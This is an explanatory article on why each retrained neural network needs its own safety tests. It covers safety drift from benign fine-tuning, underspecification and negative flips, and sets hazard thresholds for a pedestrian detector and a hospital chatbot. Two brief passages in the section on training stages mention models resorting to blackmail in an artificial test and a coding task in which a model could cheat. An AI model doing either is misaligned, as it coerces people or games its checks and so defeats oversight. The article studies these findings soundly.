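# Checking safety at every training cycle of a deep neural network

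## Why a retrained network cannot be assumed to be as safe as the last one

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a camera image or a written question, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers collect examples instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs on those examples are close to the desired ones. Some networks find pedestrians in images from a car's camera. Language models, which are very large networks trained on text, answer questions in prose.

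Developers usually train a network repeatedly, changing something each time and keeping the version that scores better. They often do this many times before release and at regular intervals afterwards. Checking safety at every training cycle means testing whether each new version still behaves safely, instead of relying on earlier results. Those results may not hold for the new version, because nobody can show just by looking at a change to a neural network that it leaves most of the network's behavior alone. In most other engineering, an engineer can usually show this for a small change, so repeating every test would be wasteful.

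### What happens in one cycle

A neural network consists of layers of connected nodes, and its *weights* are numbers that represent the strength of each connection (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training adjusts these weights. In an image network, the first layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes and the deeper layers to whole objects, without anyone programming them to do so.

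The developers settle the rest. They choose the *architecture*, which is the number, type and arrangement of the layers. They choose the *training data*; for a pedestrian detector these are images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. They set the *hyperparameters*, the settings of the training procedure itself, such as the number of passes through the data. And they choose a *loss function*, a formula that condenses the network's errors on the training data into one number. With n examples it usually has the form

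L(w) = (1/n) × (error on example 1 + … + error on example n)

where w stands for all the weights together. The training procedure works out, for each weight, how steeply L would rise if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate, another hyperparameter, sets the length of the step. The procedure repeats the step thousands or millions of times, usually estimating the slope from a small random batch of examples. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights that the developers save during training. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained network on new data, so it starts from a checkpoint rather than from random numbers.

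In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a network that finds runway signs in the view from a taxiing aircraft, with a required precision of 95%. They used an existing architecture whose loss adds up errors in the position and size of the box drawn around each sign, in the network's confidence and in the type of sign. They tried combinations of four hyperparameters and settled on batches of 13 images, at most 30 passes, a learning rate of 0.001 and a set of relative weightings for the parts of the loss. The network scored above 99% on the validation data, the images set aside for comparing settings, but did worse on the test data. When they examined the failures, they found that some conditions had too few training images and that some boxes in the training images were in the wrong place. They corrected the data, retrained the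 network and tested it again. Over several such rounds, the set of simulated images grew from 100 to 500 before the network met its target.

In each of those rounds, or *cycles*, the team changes the network or its training, retrains, and decides whether to keep the result. The retrained network is the *candidate*, and the earlier, accepted network the team compares it with is the *reference version*. Developers of language models work in much the same way. They train a base model on billions or trillions of examples and then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, alternate between further training and tests until the model meets their specification.

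### How engineers keep ordinary software safe through a change

Suppose a car's braking program contains the rule "if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, brake". That line corresponds to a requirement in the safety documents, and a reviewer can check whether it is right by reading it. If a colleague then edits the code that draws the speedometer, software tools can trace the function calls and confirm that the edit cannot affect the braking rule. The team re-runs the speedometer tests but not the braking tests.

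Software engineers call choosing which tests to rerun after an edit "regression test selection" and have studied it for thirty years. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical condition that a selection method is safe if it picks every test whose execution the edit could affect. Engineers can guarantee this by analyzing the source code before they run any tests.

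Coverage testing checks the tests themselves by recording which lines and branches of the program they have executed. If no test has reached a branch, someone must close that gap or justify it. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, calls for code inspection and coverage measurement, and the aviation software standard DO-178C requires coverage analysis for its more critical levels.

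### What "black box" means for a network

Developers can print out every weight of a neural network, so the common term "black box" can wrongly suggest that something is hidden. If the weights are frozen, the same input also always gives the same output. But developers lack a way to work out the network's behaviour from its weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of general-purpose models as "poorly understood".

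Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that engineers cannot trace a requirement directly to a network's weights, because no human can interpret them. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, explain the same difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of requirement. Engineers can write some requirements, such as "find any pedestrian within 30 metres at dusk", without knowing what is inside the component, and they can test a network against these as they would any other component. They derive other requirements from the component's internal structure. These need a different approach for a network, because no layer or group of weights is dedicated to finding pedestrians at dusk.

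Code review is much less effective for neural networks. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reviewed the literature and held workshops with Swedish automotive experts on networks for camera perception. They conclude that the source code reviews and exhaustive coverage tests of ISO 26262 do not apply to networks with hundreds of millions of weights. Reviewers should still read the training script, but a bug-free script can produce an unsafe network. Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, likewise found that inspection and restrictions on the programming language do not transfer easily to neural networks. They extracted ten recurring challenges and 54 methods for meeting them from 43 papers, but at the time the field had not agreed on which methods to use.

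Coverage cannot show which further tests a neural network needs. Every input passes through the whole network and exercises all its neurons to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, a single test case can yield 100% coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues could satisfy the aviation standard for a version of their sign detector that only reads signs out to a pilot, where compliance rests mainly on testing and document review. For versions that brake or steer the aircraft, they judged the coverage objectives "problematic" and thought the new coverage measures designed for neural networks needed more study.

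A team also cannot test every possible input. Forsberg and colleagues give the example of a 512 by 512 pixel image in which each pixel can have 2^24 colours. The number of different images is 2^24 raised to the power of 262,144, a figure with about 1.9 million digits. Most of these images are noise that no camera will ever record, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. Engineers can instead describe the network statistically, by measuring how often it is right on a sample of a given kind of image. That description applies to the network they tested, and once the weights change, they need a reason to think it still holds.

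### How far a small change spreads

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, argues from experience at Google that a small change to the data or settings can alter more than a small, known part of a network. If the distribution of one input signal changes, the network may use all its other signals differently. The paper calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extends it to hyperparameters, data selection and nearly every other adjustment. Because changes can spread this way, it is harder to justify assuming that a retrained network is as safe as the last one.

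In the training formula, adding an example changes the average error, and so changes the slope for every weight that affects the network's answer to that example. The next step then starts from slightly different weights, which changes the slopes for all the other examples too, and the difference carries on from step to step.

Two training runs that differ only slightly can produce networks with nearly the same overall accuracy that disagree on many individual inputs. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice, changing only one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, the two accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points, but by the end of training they were 90.0% and 90.12%. Over hundreds of further runs that varied only sources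 of randomness, such as the order of the images, accuracy had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point. Yet any two of the networks disagreed on about 10.7% of the 10,000 test images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports the same pattern on another set-up, where multiplying one weight by 1.001 early in a long training run led to disagreement on 5.14% of images, compared with 5.19% for runs with entirely different random seeds.

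These networks started from random weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable against small disturbances during fine-tuning, although stability varied a good deal between tasks and more pre-training sometimes reduced it in language models. This is only partly reassuring, because their experiments compare two copies that go through the same further training. The copies can end up close to each other even if both have moved away from the version they came from.

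Retraining can also leave many weights effectively unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on example answers left only 6% to 15% of the weights effectively unchanged, while reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, left between 68.5% and 96% unchanged. But the weights that did change were scattered across nearly all parts of the network, so a team could not assume that a given region was untouched. These sparse updates also produced large gains in performance, so the share of weights that changed is a poor guide to how much the behaviour has changed.

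Regression test selection loses its guarantee when a component is retrained. Qin and colleagues write that no analysis of the source code can determine which tests matter for such a component, so whether a selection is safe has to be determined by experiment. In their simulation of a two-armed robot fitting a peg into a hole, they replaced the trained module that reaches for the object with another version. Depending on the pair of versions, the success rate of the whole task rose by as much as 55 percentage points or fell by as much as 59.

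### Training protects only what someone measures

Most behaviour survives most retraining, because a network that lost it would score badly. But retraining can change behaviour that does not affect the score. Training lowers the loss, and the team then picks the candidate with the best selection score, such as accuracy on the validation data. If two sets of weights give the same loss and the same score, nothing in the cycle favours the safer one. A *safety property* is a testable statement about behaviour that must stay true, together with the conditions in which it must hold. The cycle protects a safety property only to the extent that the loss or the selection score measures it.

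In an invented example, a car's pedestrian detector is validated on images containing 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 use wheelchairs. The reference version finds 9,500 pedestrians, including 95 of the wheelchair users. The candidate finds 9,600, but only 70 of the wheelchair users. The score rises from 95% to 96%, so a team that looks only at the score will keep the candidate, although it misses wheelchair users six times as often. The loss does little to prevent this, because it averages over all examples and the gain on other pedestrians outweighs the decline on wheelchair users.

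A score can also leave out a whole type of error. Dmitriev and colleagues defined precision on ordinary images as the number of correctly detected signs divided by the number of signs present, so reporting signs where there were none did not lower the score. They caught these false detections using a separate set of images, some without any sign, on which the right answer was to report nothing. Which error matters more can also change from one minute to the next. In an example from Forsberg and colleagues, a camera-based aircraft landing system must not mistake a motorway for a runway when far out, and must not overlook an obstacle when close to the ground.

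*Safety drift* is an unintended change in safety behaviour caused by a change in training, and researchers have measured it many times. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world, therefore calls for an impact analysis of each safety-relevant change and warns against releasing an update merely because it improves average benchmark performance. Adding a safety term to the loss helps, but only for the examples and the kind of error that the term covers.

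### A hospital model, retrained every week

The pedestrian detector has one narrow task, and its developers can describe in advance the distances, light and weather in which it must work. A language model in a hospital is harder to check because people can type anything into it and someone has to decide whether an answer is unsafe.

In this hypothetical example, a hospital fine-tunes a general language model to answer questions from patients and nurses about medicines, symptoms and appointments. Every week the team produces a candidate by fine-tuning the version in use on recent conversations that staff have corrected. The selection score is the share of answers that staff rate as helpful. The team also keeps a *safety suite*, a fixed set of tests for the safety properties, which consists of 1,000 prompts. In some, a patient describes chest pain and the model must direct them to emergency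 care. Others ask for a dose above the permitted maximum, or for details from another patient's record. A *judge*, which may be a doctor or another model, labels each answer as safe or unsafe. The first version answers 20 prompts (2%) unsafely, and the hospital accepts it as its first reference version.

In the second week, many of the staff's corrections shorten long-winded replies. The candidate has learned to be brief, and staff rate it as more helpful. It may also have stopped telling patients which two medicines they must not take together. Neither the helpfulness score nor a comparison of the old and new weights would show this, so the team has to test the candidate on the same 1,000 prompts. Even if it again gives 20 unsafe answers, it may not be as safe as the previous network, because those answers could be to 20 different prompts.

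## Which changes erode safety, and by how much

In each training cycle, a team may change the random seed, architecture, hyperparameters, training data or stages of training. Researchers have measured the effects of all of these, though not equally well. Studies of image classifiers mostly count the images that the previous network classified correctly and the updated one gets wrong, while studies of language models mostly measure how often a model answers harmful requests. The measured effects range from no change to a fall of more than 60 percentage points in refusals. The kind of change alone is rarely enough to predict the size of the effect.

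### A new random seed

The smallest possible change is to retrain the same network with a different random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Summers and Dinneen's retrained classifiers had nearly equal accuracy but disagreed on about a tenth of the images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) asked whether such networks also differ in ways that matter once people rely on them.

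A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different networks that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. A set of equations with more unknowns than equations has the same problem, because many solutions fit equally well.

Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin spots with ink before photographing them, and a network trained on such misleading data can learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. Every retrained copy would tend to have the same fault, because relying on the ink raises the score. Underspecification, by contrast, produces faults that differ from copy to copy, so tests on one copy do not reveal the faults of the next.

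D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They ran *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The seed mattered much less for changes in brightness, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was only weakly correlated with accuracy on damaged ones, so a team could not have found the copies that did best on damaged photographs by picking the highest scorers on ordinary ones.

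Starting from a shared checkpoint helped only in part. The same researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network from one pre-trained checkpoint. Any two copies disagreed on 6.4% of the ordinary photographs, compared with 16.0% for ResNet-50. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that pre-trained networks are more stable. But two copies of the larger network disagreed on 25.3% of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images and 0.1 on ordinary ones.

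D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights at the fine-tuning stage. The copies' scores varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared the copies' calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. Two copies had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The researchers also tested ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions. On one skin type, the copies' accuracy differed more than sampling noise readily explains (p = 0.03), but noise could account for the differences on the three other skin types tested, and the researchers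 call these results exploratory.

### A new architecture

Teams often replace an architecture with a more accurate one. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied what users lose in such an upgrade. They call an image a *negative flip* if the old network classified it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is an image that the old network got wrong and the new one gets right. The two rates are shares of all test images, and together they account for the whole change in accuracy:

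new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

A new network can therefore gain five points of accuracy by correcting the old network's errors on 5% of the images and making no new ones, or by correcting errors on 12% and making new ones on 7%. In a safety suite, the counterpart of a negative flip is a *newly failing case*, a test that the reference version passed and the candidate fails.

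Yan and colleagues compared many pairs of classifiers on ImageNet and found negative flips, images that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong, in every pair. Two copies of ResNet-152 with different starting weights both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences divide evenly into positive and negative flips, replacing one copy with the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of the images without improving accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 greatly reduced the error rate but still caused negative flips on 3% of the images. In many upgrades, the negative flip rate was of the same order as the gain in accuracy.

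A retrained network repeats most of the old network's errors. In one experiment, two copies of a smaller network had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%. If their errors were unrelated, the old copy would be right and the new copy wrong on 0.6976 × 0.3029, or about 21%, of the images. The measured rate of these negative flips was 6.44%, less than a third of that. Networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, so most earlier test results still hold after an update.

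Yan and colleagues introduce the problem with photo-sorting software, where a new mistake is an annoyance. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) considers malware detection, where a negative flip can be a known malicious program that the updated detector lets through. It also studies *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Angioni and colleagues searched for the most damaging alteration separately for each classifier. Even when they moved to state-of-the-art classifiers that were more robust overall, the new classifier failed on some images for which they had found no successful attack on the old one. The exact count depends on how good the search is, because it may have missed attacks that would have worked on the old classifier.

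Updates that add new categories can also cause negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a training method that reduces these flips on ImageNet and a smaller image collection by favouring the categories the old network was trained on.

### Hyperparameters

Most studies of safety drift in language models take a model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tune it further. The best-known early experiments, reported in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), used Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor forecast for current models.

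To measure safety, Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers with a score of 5.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. The official guidelines recommended batches of 128 examples and a learning rate of 0.00002. When the researchers raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and used batches of 16, 32 or 64, the harmfulness rate generally rose as the batches got smaller or the learning rate larger. They suggest that larger and less stable steps moved the weights further from the state in which the model refused. More passes through the data did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a model learns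 its training examples too closely and becomes worse at other tasks, including answering harmful requests. A low harmfulness rate after long training can therefore be a sign that the model is damaged.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, saw a similar pattern in newer models. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, and compared two settings for how strongly the additional weights act. Safety changed under both settings. The changes were largest after one pass through the data and smaller after three.

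*Lost in Refusal* (2026) separates the effect of an update's size from that of its content. The researchers fine-tuned a model on instructions and calculated how much each weight had changed. Adding the full changes to the original model raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 percentage points in one training run. Adding a quarter of each change still raised the rate by 4.0 points on average over three runs, and the researchers detected no fall in the score on the task itself. They also detected no rise in unsafe answers with either of two random updates that were as large as the real one in every part of the network. A gentler fine-tune may therefore reduce the loss of safety without preventing it, and the distance the weights move is not enough to explain that loss.

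### Ordinary training data

Fine-tuning on harmful answers makes a model harmful, but Qi and colleagues found that harmfulness also rose after fine-tuning on data that nobody had chosen for a harmful purpose. They used Alpaca, a similar collection called Dolly, and LLaVA-Instruct, which consists of instructions and answers about images. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one pass through Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly, and from 0% to 18.8% with LLaVA-Instruct. The starting rates differ because the researchers used each collection's own system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message.

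For both models and all three collections, safety deteriorated more in answers about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than in answers about other subjects. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training or the pretraining data covered some subjects less well than others.

In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on newer models with the SafeTune software library. They fine-tuned four small open models with LoRA for one pass on up to five types of harmless data. For each result, they averaged the model's refusal rate on harmful requests across seven benchmarks. The table gives this average before fine-tuning and the change afterwards, in percentage points. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

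| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions (Dolly) | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less often than before, and Gemma fine-tuned on mathematics stayed the same. Mathematics did little harm, while Dolly did a lot to every model. The effect of code depended almost entirely on the model. It cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but left Qwen's almost unchanged, so testing the code data on Qwen alone would not have revealed the harm to Llama.

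Each figure comes from a single training run, and safety scores vary between seeds, so differences of a few points may be noise. The average also covers only refusals of harmful requests, so a model could raise it by refusing nearly everything. Results can also differ between benchmarks. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, so two teams that each used one of these benchmarks could reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

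General benchmarks can also miss harm in the area where people will use the model. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. Its decision-quality score rose from 0.341 to 0.524, while its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts that pressed it to break fair-lending rules, the share of answers that gave reasons such as the applicant's sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and the share of refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. These fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test may have used only 24 prompts. Refusals would then have fallen from two to zero, which could easily be chance, whereas biased answers would have risen from 16 to 23. The original model already gave biased answers to most of these prompts, so the fine-tuning made an existing fault worse.

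Incidental content in the training data, such as personal information, can also affect safety. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking-support service, with and without customers' personal data. The average share of harmful requests that the models clearly refused fell from 42.6% to single digits. Safety declined in both cases, but more when the personal data was left in. Models trained on that data also disclosed sensitive identifiers, sometimes in reply to philosophical questions unrelated to bookings. Keeping the personal data but swapping the roles in the conversations reduced these leaks but did not reliably restore refusals.

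Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when it improves the model's score on the task. In *Lost in Refusal*, a small multilingual model was fine-tuned to summarise news in one sentence. Its summaries improved by 8.2 points on a standard measure of overlap with human-written ones, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points. General damage to the model may still be part of the explanation in some cases. The paper's instruction fine-tune, which raised the same measure of unsafe answers, also lowered the model's score on its own task from 6.32 to 5.89.

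### The language of the training data

Developers often test a model in English and release it in many languages. Hawkins and colleagues studied whether the language of harmless training data affects safety. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 questions and answers modelled on Dolly, read them to check that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on this data, using three seeds per language. Including the original models and variations in settings, they tested 357 models on 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of fine-tuning. Native speakers checked the translated requests.

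Fine-tuning on the same content in different languages changed safety in different directions. The smallest Gemma model complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning in every language except Irish, often twice as many, while the smallest Qwen model complied with fewer in every language except Chinese. In English, the larger Gemma model barely changed after fine-tuning on English and usually became more cautious after fine-tuning on another language. But after fine-tuning on Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Safety tests only in English would have missed this increase or even shown an improvement.

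In two thirds of the cases, fine-tuning in another language increased compliance in that language by a larger factor than English fine-tuning did in English. A large factor can reflect a small absolute increase, though, because compliance outside English usually started lower. The judging may also contain errors, since Hawkins and colleagues translated the answers back into English for an automatic judge. They argue that even an imperfect translation usually shows whether a model complied.

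Tests of general knowledge could not have replaced the safety tests. Compliance with harmful requests rose along with the knowledge score for the smallest Gemma model, but rose as the score fell for the smallest Llama model. For several other models, compliance fell while the score held steady or improved. The small Qwen model's apparent gain in safety may not be real, since after fine-tuning it also complied less with harmless requests.

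### Medicine and law, where the findings conflict

SafeTune's results show almost uniform declines in safety. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study available, found more mixed results. It analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones and others for which controlled fine-tunes could be compared with the original. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes on both general and specialised safety benchmarks, but the same model frequently improved on one benchmark and deteriorated on another.

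The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. SafeTune's average covers only refusal, while Khan and colleagues used a wider set of tests. But the 2026 medical studies, which matter most for a team like the one in the hospital example, also disagree with each other.

The worst result comes from *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), which compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts. The fine-tuned version did worse on all six safety measures, including handling of contradictions and fairness between demographic groups. The two networks have the same architecture and number of weights, so the medical training is the likely cause, but this is only one pair.

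Results are mixed when more pairs are compared. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) examines models that control robots attending to patients, and finds no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. The medical model UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. For MedGemma, the effect depended on the size of the model. Medical fine-tuning evidently does not have to make a model less safe, and can accompany better safety.

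An average harm score can also stay the same while specific risks change. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compares three medical models with three general ones from the same families. On a harm scale from 0 to 5, all six averaged between 1.24 and 1.43, too close to tell apart. In each pair, however, the medical model showed less of at least one specific risk. Two of the medical models had been trained further on biomedical texts, and the researchers describe a shift in their style. These models gave less advice on doses for patients to manage themselves, and their tone was more confident. The third medical model had been trained on clinical instructions and answers, and it gave less risky dosing advice without that shift. If the hospital's model changed as the first two did, a single harm score would not show it, even though patients might be more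 inclined to believe the model's mistakes.

These side effects are not limited to how a model handles harmful requests. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) compares ways of selecting fine-tuning examples. In its experiments, training on code improved Python programming but increased stereotype bias. Training on medical questions improved exam results but lowered scores on a test of truthfulness, whichever existing selection method the researchers used. In one of the four settings they studied, fine-tuning improved the behaviour they were trying to protect. The hospital therefore cannot tell from the published results whether its next candidate is more likely to be safer or less safe, or by how much.

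### The stage of training

Large developers usually train a language model in three stages: pre-training on text, *supervised fine-tuning* on example answers, and reinforcement learning. If one stage produces most of a model's safety behaviour, changes to that stage deserve particular attention.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) reports that most of the safety behaviour in Gemini models comes from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning together. The company's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, applied supervised fine-tuning with Gemini's own mix of data, and compared them with the released models. The tests included harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, dilemmas with a right and a wrong decision, and a programming task in which the model could cheat. The team also examined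 responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The behaviour of the partly trained and released models was "remarkably similar" across the tests, which the team had not expected.

The team warns against applying the result to other model families and adds that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. In the comments, one reader asked how broadly the team defines supervised fine-tuning, since many kinds of training can involve imitating example outputs. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be ineffective, in which case the experiment would reveal little about reinforcement learning in general. The same reader thought that the tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning does affect. A third asked how much of the behaviour was already there after pre-training, which cannot be determined by comparing two fine-tuned versions.

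These objections limit what other developers can conclude from the finding, but for Gemini it is a good reason to test carefully after any change to the supervised fine-tuning data. It is a weaker reason to test less after reinforcement learning, because it compares average rates, which can hide individual cases that have started to fail.

The experiment is also unusual because it used very large commercial models. Outside researchers can fine-tune open models freely, and small ones cheaply, so nearly all the controlled evidence since Qi and colleagues' paper comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Larger models may drift less, or differently. Developers have seldom published comparable measurements of their own updates, and some of the public evidence comes from failures after release, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

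Even if supervised fine-tuning gives Gemini most of its safety behaviour, developers can remove undesirable examples from that data and still find the undesirable behaviour in the candidate. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. The paper examines three traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning and that other models lacked: expressing negative emotions, being confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly artificial test.

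## Choosing the safety properties and the tests

A team has to test the safety of each candidate, but "Is it still safe?" is too vague to test. The team can make it testable by starting from a *hazard*, a way the system could cause harm. It then decides what the network must do to avoid the hazard, under which conditions, how to measure whether it does so, and what result is good enough.

### From a hazard to a threshold

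Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, went through these steps for an emergency braking system they built in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if the network finds one.

At a workshop, the team identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which can be fatal too, and the driver can do nothing about it. The team therefore required the car to brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian.

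The team limited the operating conditions to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one upright pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. In these conditions, the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and report at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. The team adapted these limits from earlier studies because identifying a hazard does not determine a numerical limit. The 7% limit is less lenient than it sounds because the camera takes ten images a second, which gives the network repeated chances to detect a pedestrian. In 99% of five-image sequences, the network must also miss a pedestrian no more than once.

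The table applies the same steps to the pedestrian detector and the hospital model. The two daylight rows use the limits from the simulator study, and the other figures are invented.

| Hazard | Required behaviour | Conditions | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a pedestrian by day | Detect the pedestrian | Clear daylight, within 50 m | Share of pedestrians missed | At most 7% |
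| Car hits a pedestrian at dusk | Detect the pedestrian | Dusk, headlights on, within 50 m | Share of pedestrians missed | At most 7% |
| Car brakes for no reason | Report nothing where there is no pedestrian | Clear daylight, within 80 m | False detections per 1,000 images | At most 1 |
| Patient with a heart attack stays at home | Direct the patient to emergency care | Patient describes chest pain | Share of answers that fail to do so | At most 0.5% |
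| Patient takes too much medicine | Never suggest a dose above the maximum | Questions about doses, including insistent ones | Share of answers that suggest one | At most 0.5% |
| Patient skips a medicine they need | Answer ordinary questions about it | Harmless questions about prescribed medicines | Share of questions refused | At most 5% |

Dusk has its own row because an average over day and night could hide a failure in poor light. A team also needs to test the whole system, because meeting a threshold does not remove the hazard. In Borg and colleagues' study, the car braked at the first possible moment in all 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and still hit the pedestrian in two.

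The hospital could write tests for each hazard using the method in *MedRiskEval* (2025). A language model receives the definition of one category of patient safety and writes 100 varied questions that a patient might ask. A judge model then scores each question from 1 to 5 on how well it tests that category. The hospital could have its doctors check the result.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) shows that even one set of prompts can require several measures. Across 1,100 high-risk medical queries, it separately reports how often a model gives unsafe content, how often it gives concrete harmful instructions, whether its refusals withhold the unsafe help, and whether it offers a safe alternative. Two candidate models may give the same number of unsafe answers but differ greatly in how easily a patient could act on those answers.

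Harmless requests can also lead to harmful answers. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence and found that the evidence often misled them. A judge model found no refusals among 1,600 randomly chosen answers. If the hospital's model looks things up in documents, its test suite needs prompts that come with a document containing false information.

### Limits, scores and benchmarks

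A team can compare a candidate with a fixed limit or with the reference version, and the simulator study shows why a fixed limit may not be enough. Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images not used in development. It missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres but made 2.1 false detections per 1,000 images, above the limit of 1. Adding a filter that rejects images unlike the training data reduced false detections to 0.15 per 1,000 but raised missed pedestrians to 3.2%. The system then met both limits, although it missed about 18 times as many pedestrians as before.

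The results vary even more by type of pedestrian. The filter raised the number of missed detections from 74 to 87 for the woman in the test images and from 54 to 2,600 for the man. The increase may be larger for the man because he was a construction worker and the training data contained no construction workers.

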